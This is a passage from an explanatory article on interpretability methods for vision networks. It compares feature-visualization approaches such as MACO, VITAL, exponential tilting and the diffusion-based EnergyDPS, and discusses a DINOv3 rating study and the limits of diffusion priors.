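| 5 photographs from other classes added | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 20 photographs from other classes added | 99.9% | 47.3% |

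The method does not need many reference photographs, and they don't have to come from the network's training data, but their content matters. With 20 photographs from other classes, CLIP recognized far fewer of the optimized images, though the ResNet-50 still classified nearly all of them correctly. With random photographs unrelated to the unit, the optimized images lost coherence.

This dependence is useful when a unit responds to several things. One channel in the ResNet-50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and MACO produced a single image for it. The researchers grouped the channel's strongest patches and used each group as a separate set of references, which gave one image for burritos and another for dogs.

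It also means that VITAL summarizes natural exemplars more than it searches for new patterns. If a unit responds most strongly to a pattern that no reference contains, the loss steers the image away from that pattern. VITAL will therefore miss the pattern whether it exploits the unit or reflects a real preference that photographs only partly satisfy.

### The closest distribution with a given mean

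*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Guancheng Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) treats natural images as a probability distribution, p(x), from which new images can be drawn. It looks for the distribution q(x) that stays closest to p(x) while its images reach a target mean activation, m.

They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q, p) = average of log(q(x) / p(x)) over images drawn from q.

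It is 0 if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(b · a(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and b is just large enough for the mean activation to reach m. This is called exponential tilting. To see why it is the closest, take any other distribution q′ with the same mean activation m. Inserting the formula for q gives

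D(q′, p) = D(q′, q) + b · m − log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every such q′, and D(q′, q) is smallest, at 0, when q′ equals q.

Tilting multiplies an image's relative frequency by e^b for each unit of activation. Two images with the same activation therefore stay in the same proportion, so a photograph of a goldfish remains far more common than noise that activates the goldfish logit equally. Activation maximization treats these two images as equally good.

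The alternative is a hard cutoff, which keeps only the natural images whose activation exceeds some threshold, much as researchers do when they pick a unit's strongest photographs. Its divergence is −log P, where P is the share of natural images it keeps.

Suppose a unit's activations on natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the density by exp(b · a) gives

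exp(−a²/2) · exp(b · a) = exp(−(a − b)²/2) · exp(b²/2),

which is the same bell curve moved up by b. The mean is now b, and the divergence is b²/2. For a target of 3 standard deviations, it is 9/2 = 4.5 nats. A hard cutoff needs a threshold of about 2.69 to reach the same mean. It keeps 0.35% of natural images, and −log 0.0035 is about 5.6 nats.

| | Tilting | Hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 3 | 3 |
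| Share of images below 2.69 | 38% | 0% |
| Share of images above 4 | 16% | 0.9% |
| Divergence from natural images | 4.5 nats | 5.6 nats |

The difference between tilting and a cutoff depends on the tail of the activation distribution. If activations followed an exponential distribution instead, raising their mean by 3 standard deviations would take 1.6 nats with tilting and 3 nats with a cutoff.

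A cutoff is also more sensitive than tilting to the exact target. In the Gaussian case, raising the target from 3 to 3.1 removes 28% of the images the cutoff had kept, but moves only 4% of the probability under tilting. Zhou and colleagues argue that small changes in a threshold can change what a feature seems to mean.

Tilting better preserves the relative frequency of images, including those with moderate activations, so its advantage is showing a unit's range of responses. A lower divergence does not mean that each image looks more natural, because every image above a hard cutoff is already a natural image.

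Researchers could apply tilting to a dataset by giving each photograph a weight of exp(b · a). In the Gaussian example with b = 3, a million weighted photographs would be equivalent to about 120 equally weighted ones. With b = 5, a few of the strongest photographs would have most of the weight, and the result would again resemble a list of natural exemplars. Reaching higher target activations therefore requires a source of new images.

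Searching for the most probable image under q would not solve this either, because that image can look unlike any sample from q. For pure pixel noise with a mean of grey, for example, the most probable image is uniform grey. An image that maximizes activation minus a penalty is a most probable image of this kind, which Zhou and colleagues give as one reason why super-stimuli can be unlike typical images. They therefore want to sample from q.

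### EnergyDPS: sampling with a diffusion model

The source of new images is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise, it removes a little at a time until a new picture appears that resembles its training data. EnergyDPS uses a model trained on ImageNet as a stand-in for p and steers it towards a higher activation:

1. Start from random noise.
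2. Let the diffusion model predict the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Compute the unit's activation for the predicted clean image, and find how changes to the noisy image would raise it.
4. Take the diffusion model's normal step towards a less noisy image, then add a small change in the direction that raises the activation. The size of this change depends on b.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

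The prediction in step 2 matters because vision networks learn from clean images and may respond unpredictably to noisy ones. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues had used the same approach with models of macaque V4 neurons in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023). They optimized images on one set of models and tested them on another with a different architecture. The diffusion images kept more of their effect than images from gradient ascent did, which suggests that they relied less on peculiarities of one model. When the diffusion images were made to look natural, the predicted responses were similar to those for strongly activating natural images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein also guided a diffusion model to visualize neurons in image classifiers in *DiG-IN* (2024).

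EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and exact sampling would have to average exp(b · a) over all of them. EnergyDPS uses the activation of a single predicted clean image instead. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the steering whenever the activation exceeded a cap near the target level. This prevents extreme activations but also cuts off the upper part of the tilted distribution. In practice, the method steers a diffusion model toward a target activation level, so its results do not directly test the formula for q.

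### The DINOv3 comparison

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on features from a convolutional version of DINOv3. They trained a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, on one of its middle layers and randomly picked 100 features with high activations. They tuned each method towards the activation produced by the feature's four strongest ImageNet photographs.

The comparison methods were MACO and DiffExplainer. Like EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer uses a diffusion model, but it steers the model only through the text prompt. It adjusts the numbers that represent part of the prompt until the generated images activate the feature.

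For each feature and method, six raters described what four images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. They were not told which method had made the images. Four raters were people, and two were the AI models GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
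| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

MACO and EnergyDPS reached nearly the same activation, but people rated EnergyDPS a full point higher. A natural activation level is therefore not enough to make an image natural or clear. This comparison also comes closest to a human test of target-level optimization. MACO's images, at a natural activation level, scored below 2, the rating for "only a weak or vague hint" of a shared concept.

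The human ratings come from only four people, and the printed averages match those of the first three. With all four included, the averages are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. The raters disagreed strongly about MACO. One gave it an average of 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. All four rated EnergyDPS highest, so its first place is more certain than the size of its lead.

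The result may also be weak evidence about MACO as Fel and colleagues designed it. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a direct search over pixels, without mentioning fixed Fourier magnitudes. If the experiment used this method, the comparison is with a pixel search that uses random transformations. The main inference still holds, because it requires only two methods whose images produce equal activations but differ in clarity.

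The raters judged whether they could see a shared concept, but nobody checked whether the feature responds to that concept. Four realistic pictures of candles would earn a high rating even if the feature responds to something else in them. The study also had no ratings for the four photographs that activate the feature most strongly, so it doesn't show whether EnergyDPS helps people more than those photographs do.

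Ratings also differ by type of unit. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features, and the average was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features. Even when images are made with a diffusion model and activate a unit about as strongly as natural images do, they can be unclear if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

### Different images at the same activation

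Very different patterns of response can produce the same activation. In this experiment, the activation was 0.3 times the feature's highest value over 16 × 16 positions plus 0.7 times its average, with negative values counted as zero. A value of 16 at every position gives an activation of 16, and so does a value of about 53 at one position and 0 elsewhere. An image filled with a faint texture and an image with one vivid object can therefore both reach the target activation.

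Zhou and colleagues also show that the content of an image can change while its activation stays roughly the same. They steered EnergyDPS towards both a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match with the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly. In another test, they steered towards the pixels of a reference picture, and the images came to resemble it, again with little change in the feature's activation.

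The content of an image can also change with the activation. For one feature, images with low activations mostly showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only images that matched the activations of the strongest photographs could conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and miss its response to courts.

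This is a single example, and its images come from the sampler. Running photographs with matching activations through the network would show whether real courts and balls follow the same order. The example is still a good reason to aim for several natural activation levels, because natural images activate a unit over a range of levels.

### What the diffusion model adds and hides

A diffusion model produces realistic pictures even without steering, so part of EnergyDPS's advantage in the ratings and quality scores comes from the diffusion model. To test its influence, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, while the NRQM score barely changed and also stayed above MACO's. A model trained only on faces is unlikely to be a good guide to features for candles or mesh,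 so high image quality is poor evidence that an image shows what a feature responds to.

Realistic images can also activate a feature only weakly. DEXTER, which searches for actual words to put in a prompt, reached an activation of only 1.4 for a feature where the other methods reached about 15. Its images could look plausible without showing what activates the feature, perhaps because no short description captures the feature.

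Stronger steering moved the images further from the diffusion model's ordinary output. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, KID, a distance between sets of images similar to FID, rose from 29.7 at an activation of 6.17 to 64.7 at 16.17. A set of real photographs of hearts would also differ from a random mixture of photographs, so the increase alone doesn't show that the images became unnatural. Comparing them with the feature's natural exemplars would be more informative.

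The greater risk is that a diffusion model hides what a network uses. One trained on photographs would almost never produce images like the nearly blank ones that Gupta and colleagues found for DINOv3, so EnergyDPS would probably show a realistic object without revealing that the network also responds to such images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss non-natural evidence that matters to the model. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues warn that assumptions about natural images can obscure a model's biases, and Görgün and colleagues say that generative models may add artefacts of their own.

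Researchers could look for hidden features by optimizing an image's pixels until it activates a unit as strongly as the EnergyDPS images do, then checking whether that activation depends on earlier units that are inactive for both the EnergyDPS images and photographs.
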